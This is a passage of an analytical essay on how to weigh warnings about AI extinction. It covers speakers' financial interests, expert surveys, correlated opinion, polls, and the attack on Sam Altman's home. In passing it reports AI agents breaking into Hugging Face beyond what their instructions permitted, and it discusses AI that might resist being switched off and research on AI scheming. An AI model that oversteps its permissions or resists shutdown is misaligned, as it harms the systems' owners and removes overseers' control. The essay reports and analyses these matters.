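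Cal Newport noticed that the proposal committed Anthropic to very little. In a newspaper essay, much of it reprinted in Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), he points out that the company would slow down only if that were possible, and would carry on as long as less cautious developers did. A cynical company would make this kind of offer, but so would a sincere one that thought stopping alone would hand the lead to someone reckless. A better test would be whether Anthropic supported a rule that hurt it more than its rivals, such as a limit on the largest models that exempted small firms. If it did, the capture theory would be much less plausible.

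Newport calls the companies' behavior "doom trolling" and offers two explanations, both of which he considers monstrous. Either they believe their products might cause a catastrophe, in which case they should stop building them at once, or they don't, and are spreading anxiety for profit. But people who sincerely believe in the danger may also continue because they expect someone else to build the technology anyway or, as Smith suggests, because they hope it will make them immortal. These may be bad reasons, but hypocrisy doesn't make a warning false, just as a doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking causes cancer.

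By September, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) had come closer to one answer. He allows that the share sale may have influenced OpenAI, but says that the more he talks to sources connected to the companies, the more he thinks a commitment to futurist ideas drives the companies' irresponsible behavior. His view seems the best reading of the evidence so far. Many of the people giving these warnings believe them, and the warnings sometimes also help their employers.

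The charge that warnings are marketing fails when critics use it against results that others can check. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour says the agents that attacked Hugging Face were programs doing what people had set them up to do, and that the story of an escape makes AI look more powerful. He is right that OpenAI had loosened the safeguards. But the agents' instructions didn't permit the attack, and many of them acknowledged this in writing.

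Seymour extends the charge to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which he says built on the work of two mathematicians. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves, but a computer has checked the proof, and its validity doesn't depend on whether OpenAI wanted to impress investors.

### What the other speakers gain

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown would cost it a lot of money. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal calls it "extremely silly" to treat Huang as unbiased because he says not to panic. Huang would probably sound calm whether or not the danger was real, so his calm is little evidence of safety. Reassurances from investors such as Marc Andreessen are weak evidence for the same reason, as are those from Barnett and colleagues, whose start-up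 would suffer if governments restricted AI. But that financial interest doesn't affect whether Barnett and colleagues' argument about gradient descent is sound.

If Amodei's alarm and Huang's calm are both supposed to sell AI, commercial interest can explain any statement. A critic who wants to use it as evidence needs to say in advance which message a speaker seeking profit would choose, and argue for that choice. The answer may depend on the business, since Amodei's company sells models and gains from making them look powerful, while Huang's sells chips and mainly needs its customers to keep building.

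People outside the companies have interests too. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, but adds that this "doesn't invalidate the warnings". Critics of the industry also have things to sell. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), by Bender, Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney, offers people frightened by the warnings a reading list whose first item is Bender and Hanna's own book, *The AI Con*.

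Since almost everyone has some interest, it helps to look for statements that go against it:

| Speaker | What they may gain | A statement that would cost them something |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | A product that looks powerful; rules that hold back rivals | "Customers shouldn't trust the model we sell now" |
| Chip maker | More sales if nobody slows down | "Our customers should build less" |
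| Start-up or its investors | Lighter rules | "Companies like ours need a license" |
| Departing employee | Attention, a book deal, a job in advocacy | "My old employer handled this well" |
| Safety nonprofit | Grants and influence | "This danger is smaller than we feared" |
| Critic of AI hype | Readers and speaking invitations | "AI can now do what I said it couldn't" |

An admission that goes against a speaker's own side deserves more weight than a statement from the same person that suits it. For example, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. METR published an account in which a researcher wrote that the 2025 biology trial had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Pinker admitted that he had underestimated language models.

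Actions that cost a company money can also be ambiguous evidence of its motives. Singal reports that in September OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Holding back a product loses sales, but it also makes the product sound powerful. Outsiders who had tested the model could say whether the concerns were justified.

### What building AI qualifies someone to judge

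Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a political scramble, and is dismayed that so few journalists asked what the warning was based on. Most assumed that the people who make the technology know best. When Geoffrey Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered only "Wow. Oh my god." Felix Simon, who studies news coverage of AI at Oxford, says in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

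Ball reports that Bender has complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She urges people to resist a "hierarchy of expertise" with computer science at the top, according to the newsletter AI Humanist. Her complaint is fair because a forecast of extinction draws on several subjects, and hardly anyone is an expert in more than one or two of them.

Someone who trains models knows how fast they are improving, what goes wrong in training, and what colleagues say informally. That person may also have used models the public hasn't seen. Few outsiders can match this knowledge. It is directly relevant to whether developers can build AI that does what they intend, but much less relevant to whether a power company would notice an intruder, governments would cooperate, or a virus could reach every inhabited island.

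Security specialists know how attackers get through barriers and how defenders remove them. In July, for example, Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents. Social scientists have studied how institutions respond to warnings, and when people hand over decisions they later want back. They can also catch mistakes that machine-learning researchers miss. Summerfield and colleagues found weaknesses in experiments on AI scheming by comparing them with studies of ape language, a subject few AI engineers have reason to know.

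Forecasters are used to assigning probabilities to events and learning from their errors. That skill helps most with questions that resolve within a year or two. The superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics should have asked the people building the models.

Bender's own expertise has limits of the same kind. She explains to El Español that people imagine a mind behind any fluent text because, until recently, there always was one. A linguist is well qualified to make this point. It is a good reason to doubt a chatbot's claim to have feelings, but it is less relevant to whether a program can break into a server.

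It helps to ask which step of the argument an expert knows about. Hinton's Nobel Prize is a reason to listen to him about what neural networks may learn to do. It is a much weaker reason to accept his probability that the whole chain of events will happen, and he calls such numbers wild guesses.

### Do skeptics just not know the arguments?

People who work on AI safety sometimes suspect that other AI researchers are calm because they haven't read the literature. Severin Field tested this with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

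Many of the experts surveyed knew little or nothing of the basic vocabulary of AI safety. When asked about instrumental convergence, 63% said they had never heard of it or had heard only the name, while 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract understates their familiarity by giving 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. Still, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

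Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. People who knew the safety vocabulary leaned toward the second view. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

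Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it, but the data support this only weakly. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

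Even that 5% may not be an effect of knowledge. About 9% of the respondents worked in AI safety, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey. They knew the terms because of their jobs, and many had presumably chosen those jobs because they were already worried. Similarly, people who think astrology is nonsense rarely learn what a trine is, but that isn't why they doubt it. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a hostile reader could use the same survey to argue that ignorance causes alarm.

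Teaching people the arguments would better test whether skepticism comes from ignorance. Field gave each respondent a short text to read, in some cases a warning by Stuart Russell or Leopold Aschenbrenner, and found no significant change in their views. A few minutes' reading teaches little, but eight weeks of study and argument hardly changed the skeptics' views in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Ignorance can't explain those skeptics' doubts, though it may still explain a particular remark. If an eminent researcher says we can simply unplug a dangerous AI, it is worth finding out whether they have considered a system that tries to prevent this.

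### The communities and their money

Much of the vocabulary in Field's survey came from a small social circle. According to Ara, the young Yudkowsky was fascinated by the Extropians, a movement of radical optimists who hoped superintelligence would bring a golden future. He came to fear that superintelligent machines would be harder to control than the Extropians imagined, and decided that his peers weren't thinking clearly enough. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote intensively about how to reason better. His readers began to call themselves rationalists, and editors later collected the writing as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

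Effective altruism overlaps with this community. People from both movements went on to found, fund and staff organizations that study AI risk, and some joined the companies that build AI, so the industry and its most worried critics partly share their origins. Jacobin describes Amodei as close to effective altruism before he founded Anthropic.

They also share some donors. The best known is Dustin Moskovitz, who gives through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report, paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's project and funded most of the biosecurity papers that 1a3orn criticized. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Moskovitz is also an investor in Anthropic, and that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022.

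Three prominent AI safety advocates, including Kokotajlo, reposted Coxon's resignation within 15 minutes, and a Coefficient Giving program officer was the fourteenth person to repost it. Townhall, a conservative site, presents this as part of a suspicious pattern. But advocates who follow AI news all day would repost a dramatic resignation quickly with or without a plan, so the speed is very weak evidence of one. Coxon has denied working with any outside group, and the Washington Post, as quoted by the blogger Althouse (2026) in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, wrote that people on the right had called him a plant "with little evidence". Townhall itself concedes that the pattern doesn't necessarily disprove Coxon's claims.

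A better objection in the same article is that Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic, which limits how much he could have learned there. That would matter a great deal if he were the only witness to what the staff believe, but Hubinger and Marks had also been there and largely agreed with him.

Funding matters more for the field as a whole than for any one person. If the main donors think AI risk is important, they will mostly support people who agree, and young researchers who doubt it will find other careers. A survey of AI safety researchers will then find a great deal of worry even if the case for worry is weak. The same thing happens in other fields. People who study earthquakes, for example, mostly think earthquakes are worth studying. This selection is a reason to put little weight on how many people in the field are worried, and to look at their findings instead. Donors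 with strong views can also pay for fair tests, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's project, which gave skeptics half the places.

### "Far too weird"

In a New York Times column that Singal quotes, Newport argues that AI leaders speak in apocalyptic tones because this is "how Rationalists always think about A.I.," not because they have seen evidence that the rest of us haven't. People in Rationalist circles take it for granted that AI will advance rapidly and transform the world, and regard anyone who talks differently as uninformed.

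This is a serious argument about testimony. If members of a group would have predicted catastrophe in 2010, before the current systems existed, you learn little about those systems from hearing them predict it today. Insiders' fear alone therefore doesn't show that they know something terrible. But the argument doesn't apply to evidence that outsiders can see for themselves, such as the transcripts from Hugging Face.

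Newport is less careful on his own blog, where he writes that the companies' staff are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". Singal calls this reasoning the "weirdo argument". He grants that the rationalist world is heavily male and includes polyamory, sex parties and "lots of other weird stuff", and admits that he may be biased as a donor to effective altruism. He replies that none of this bears on whether the claims about AI are true.

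Singal is right that odd people can be correct, but that doesn't answer Newport's point about shared assumptions. Conventional accountants who had all learned about AI from the same few books would have the same problem, so an outsider should worry about the community's shared reading rather than its parties.

Personal attacks have become common on both sides. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in October that opponents of AI safety were mainly attacking people, especially effective altruists. On their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna introduced *AI 2027*'s writers by remarking that they were all connected with the forum LessWrong, and made fun of Kokotajlo's credentials. His 2021 forecasts would have been a better target, since anyone can compare them with what happened.

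In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and then attack his honor. The second part contains nothing about AI, so a reader can skip it.

### Counting people who agree

If ten people independently read a thermometer and report 30 degrees, you can be very confident. If one person reads it and tells the other nine, you still have only one reading. Most groups are somewhere between these cases, and statisticians have a formula for averaging the estimates of n people whose errors are equally correlated:

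number of independent estimates they are worth = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. Nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed the open letter of summer 2026. If r were only 0.1 for them, their average opinion would be as reliable as the average of about 10 independent opinions, and a million more signatures wouldn't raise that number above 10. For twenty people from unrelated fields with an r of 0.01, the number would be about 17.

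Nobody has measured r for AI researchers, so these figures only show how quickly a large number can shrink. Agreement alone doesn't prove that r is high. Surgeons agree about washing their hands because the evidence is good, and close colleagues may agree about AI because each has watched a model misbehave. It helps to know whether people reached their views separately, and whether they held them before seeing the evidence they now cite. Hinton, for example, came to his fears after decades of building neural networks rather than through Yudkowsky's forum, so his agreement with the rationalists should count for more than another rationalist's would.

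Skeptics have circles too. In September, Newport appeared on Adam Becker's podcast, Dreaming Against The Machine, in the episode *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026). Becker is also a source for Ara's account of Yudkowsky. Ball's essay relies on Bender for its complaint about experts. The marketing charge that appears in both Jacobin and Internazionale is a single argument by Seymour. Skeptics who read and interview each other can repeat a mistake as easily as rationalists can, and one who cites a dozen such essays may have only two or three separate reasons.

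In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Benjamin Riley describes AI skeptics as a diverse community and objects to lumping them together. Their arguments against extinction differ. LeCun doubts that language models can reach human intelligence, Pinker doubts that intelligence brings a desire for power, and Seymour denies that a language model has goals at all. A discovery that refuted one argument might not refute the others, so their agreement counts for more than it would if all three had made the same argument.

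Agreement between the camps is even more informative. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, calls OpenAI's hacking experiments reckless and expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on as they are. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence may kill everyone, was at least as alarmed by the same events. Both conclude that AI agents can already do serious damage to computer systems, and because they share few assumptions, their agreement is unlikely to come from a shared habit of thought.

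## What alarming language does to the public and to policy

Knowing who is speaking can help you judge whether a warning is true, but not how it will affect the people who hear it. Shouting "fire" in a crowded theater may cause a deadly crush even if there is a fire, and a false alarm may do some good by revealing that the exits are locked.

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The word "fearmongering" implies that the danger is exaggerated, while "not constructive" means that talking about it is unhelpful. These are separate claims and need separate evidence.

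### Why one resignation reached 100 million views

Jacob Coxon was not the first researcher to leave an AI company with a public warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones:

| Who resigned | When | From | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
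| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | AI's builders believe it "could kill us all" | Over 100 million within days |

Axios put Coxon's total at more than 110 million views. X can count the same reader more than once, so Lichtenberg is wrong to describe these as 100 million accounts. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by how X counts views.

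One possible explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When many people repeat a warning, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so more people repeat it. Some join in because they treat other people's alarm as evidence, and others because they don't want to look complacent. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true claim as readily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

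A simple model shows how a large crowd can agree on the basis of very little evidence. Suppose each person privately receives a hint about whether a danger is real, and each hint is right two times out of three. People then announce their opinions one after another. If the first two say the danger is real, the third should agree even if their own hint suggests otherwise, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone who follows is in the same position and does the same. A million people can therefore agree on the basis of two hints, and two hints that agree are both wrong one time in five.

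Lichtenberg argues instead that anger about data centers had already made the public receptive to warnings about AI. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks of AI, there was no public backlash to add force to his warning. By September 2026, at least 71% of Americans opposed building a data center near them, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict the industry after initially welcoming it.

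The two explanations are compatible, since a cascade starts more easily among people who are already angry. But hostility to data centers can't be the full explanation. Leike posted when hardly anyone was protesting against them. Sharma resigned just as public opinion was turning against them, yet his post drew about a sixth as many views in its first two days as Leike's did in total. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centers as "two distinct channels", but doesn't test this.

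The posts also differed more than Lichtenberg allows. Leike criticized his employer's priorities, and Sharma's "peril" was vague. Coxon wrote about everyone dying and gave a date. Then Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed in public and added a number. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which made the danger easier to imagine. Any of these differences could have mattered, and one viral post isn't enough to show which did.

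### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings draw attention away from other problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds it suspicious that executives called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms.

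The warnings could be convenient for executives without distracting anyone. The distraction claim is true only if people who hear about extinction give less attention to something else, which researchers can test.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

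Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. This is how those ratings differed from the control group's:

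| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, possibly by chance |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Up 0.36, possibly by chance | Up 0.07, possibly by chance |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, possibly by chance |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three would look significant by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

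This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence for the view in the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that worries about AI tend to reinforce each other. The rise in the first row fits that view, but the rise was smaller in the third experiment.

The experiments also leave out legislators, funders and editors, who have the least attention to spare. Participants can give every harm the top rating, but a legislative committee has limited hearings, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a newspaper has one front page. Extinction could therefore displace other subjects there even if no reader cares less about them. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from seeing weeks of coverage. Surveys such as *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and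 governance of AI* record some officials' opinions but don't show how extinction talk affects their agendas. A better test of Lennard's claim would count hearings, grants and news stories about present harms before and after September 2026.

### What the polls asked

The share of Americans who worry that AI will end humanity seems to range from 27% to 73%, depending on the poll. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken three months before Coxon resigned. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers a survey of 2,064 adults that Public First ran for Politico the week after he resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September.

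| Poll | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September 13–15 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

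Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) adds together Politico's three categories, combining people who are almost certain that everyone will die with people who might call a 5% chance "moderate". Quinnipiac's 73% has an even lower threshold, since someone can reasonably be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction. The wording of the threat matters too. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race.

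Most of this worry predates Coxon's post. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% said it was developing too fast in an AP-NORC poll published in October. The wording and the pollsters differ, but a large shift should still have been visible.

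Polls that repeated the same questions also show little change. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a record for that question. But the September poll sampled 1,277 people, so a three-point rise could easily be chance. None of the repeated questions mentions extinction, so fear of extinction could still have jumped.

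Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports more recent figures of 61% and 44%. The Blaze's figures from Politico's poll add up to 72% on the left and 61% on the right who saw at least a moderate risk, though both The Blaze and Talking Points Memo stressed how closely the parties agreed. If the gap keeps growing, people may start to judge the warnings by which party repeats them.

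### From attention to policy

Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing it. Common Dreams reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and a testing regime were in place. Rules like those could address present harms as well as future ones, which is some evidence that the two concerns don't have to compete in politics.

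The Straits Times reported that little federal action had followed by late September. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November, so quick legislation was unlikely.

The polls show why politicians could express alarm without acting on it. In The Argument's survey, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Another 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of the people who thought extinction likely. The pollsters suggest that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Some respondents may also have agreed that extinction was "likely" without giving it much thought.

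Support for a slowdown also depends on the choices a pollster offers. In Politico's survey, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered more options, 30% chose to stop development until the systems' safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow it down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people wanted slower development, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so a politician can truthfully cite public opinion in support of either a slowdown or a race.

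People agree more about safeguards. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed the companies down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize human control of AI, and about as many want the government to protect workers. Most people evidently don't think they have to choose between preventing a distant loss of control and protecting workers now.

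### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to an outer gate but injured nobody, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses and had written warnings of human extinction.

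In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder and carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to El Nuevo Día's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). He also faces federal charges. On July 8 a judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and has called the case a property crime at most. No court had yet ruled on his guilt or on what part his beliefs about AI had played.

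Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, takes it as settled that the attacker acted because he believed AI would destroy humanity. Abrams argues more broadly that people who think the end is near will accept more risk and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. His examples are the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths whose leader came to endorse violence to stop AI.

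These examples show that apocalyptic beliefs can accompany violence, but they were chosen because violence occurred. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone, so the belief alone is a very poor predictor of violence.

A tiny effect could still matter with a huge audience. Suppose a message reaches 50 million people and pushes one in 10 million toward violence. That would make five people dangerous, too few for any poll or experiment to detect. Nobody knows the true rate for AI warnings, so Abrams's claim is plausible but unproven.

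Liron Shapira, a member of the campaign group Pause AI and host of the podcast *Doomed Debates*, argued the opposite days after the attack. The suspect had joined Pause AI's online chat and posted about 30 messages. Shapira says that when he hinted at taking matters into his own hands, other members firmly told him they didn't do that.

Shapira was also defending Eliezer Yudkowsky, after Marc Andreessen and others had called Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* an incitement to violence. Yudkowsky was proposing that governments enforce a treaty with airstrikes, as they use force under agreements in other areas of international law. Even if that is reckless, it gives a private citizen no license to attack an executive. Shapira's guest, the investor Steven Balik, said that anyone who mentions airstrikes is calling for bombing, and he called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". If heated language makes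 violence more likely, that label could too.

Under American law, speech is incitement only if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A sincere warning about superintelligence falls far short of that standard. But a lawful, sincere and true warning can still influence someone unstable, so showing that it isn't incitement doesn't fully answer Abrams. The attack isn't evidence that the warning is false, either. Abrams doesn't ask anyone to hide the danger, and calls it "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be open about risks. The remaining disagreement is mostly about tone and whether a softer one could convey a danger of this size.

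### When fear leads to action

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much scarier than others. The scarier booklets made students more worried and more inclined to get vaccinated, but didn't lead more of them to do it. Adding a campus map showing the health center and a request to plan a time to go did increase vaccinations. About 28% of students who received these with a booklet got the injection, compared with about 3% of those who received only a booklet. Some fear seemed necessary too, because the map and request did little for students who hadn't read about the danger.

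In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, covering more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior. They worked better when they also told people that they could do something effective. The review found no conditions in which frightening messages reliably backfired, although a well-known theory predicts that they will if they don't offer people something effective to do, because people will manage their fear by denying or avoiding the danger. Fear on its own therefore seems to be weak more often than harmful.

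This is hard to apply to AI because a tetanus injection protects the person who gets it, while individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from superintelligence. A reader can write to a legislator or join a campaign, but one person's effort will make very little difference. When AP asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about AI, he mentioned the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

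Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that this is part of why extinction messages have not produced lasting public action. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They write that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. The paper came out ten months before Coxon's post, but polls since then mostly fit its argument. Its findings are more useful to a campaigner who wants people to act on AI in general than to someone who specifically fears extinction, because a message about jobs may win support for retraining programs that do nothing to keep superintelligence under control.

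### Reporting or issuing a warning

A journalist covering a warning like Hubinger's can keep its force without making it stronger than it is. For example:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. This is his personal judgment about systems nobody has built, and he considers the risk from present models low. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump opposes the ban.

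This is less exciting than "AI could kill us all", but readers can check every sentence, and they learn from the last one where a decision is being made. The number of people who shared the warning belongs in a separate story about public opinion, because placing it beside the claim makes popularity look like evidence. Polls belong there too, with their wording and dates. An editor who worries about neglecting present harms can address that by assigning reporters to them, since playing down the extinction warning wouldn't produce any coverage of biased hiring software.

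The most alarming phrasing of a warning may also spread furthest. People who exaggerate to get attention will lose credibility when a predicted date passes without the disaster or a critic checks the claim. But understating a danger they believe in would also mislead the public, just as an engineer who thinks a bridge will collapse would mislead people by writing that it could be improved.

They should also suggest a specific step and be honest about how much it can achieve. For example, readers can ask their representative this week to support independent safety testing, though testing may not be enough if the danger is as great as the speaker thinks. Anyone who tells a large audience that a few companies may kill everyone should say plainly that violence against those companies' employees is wrong, and that attacking one company wouldn't stop the others. They also need someone to read the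 replies, because a person thinking of acting alone may say so there first.
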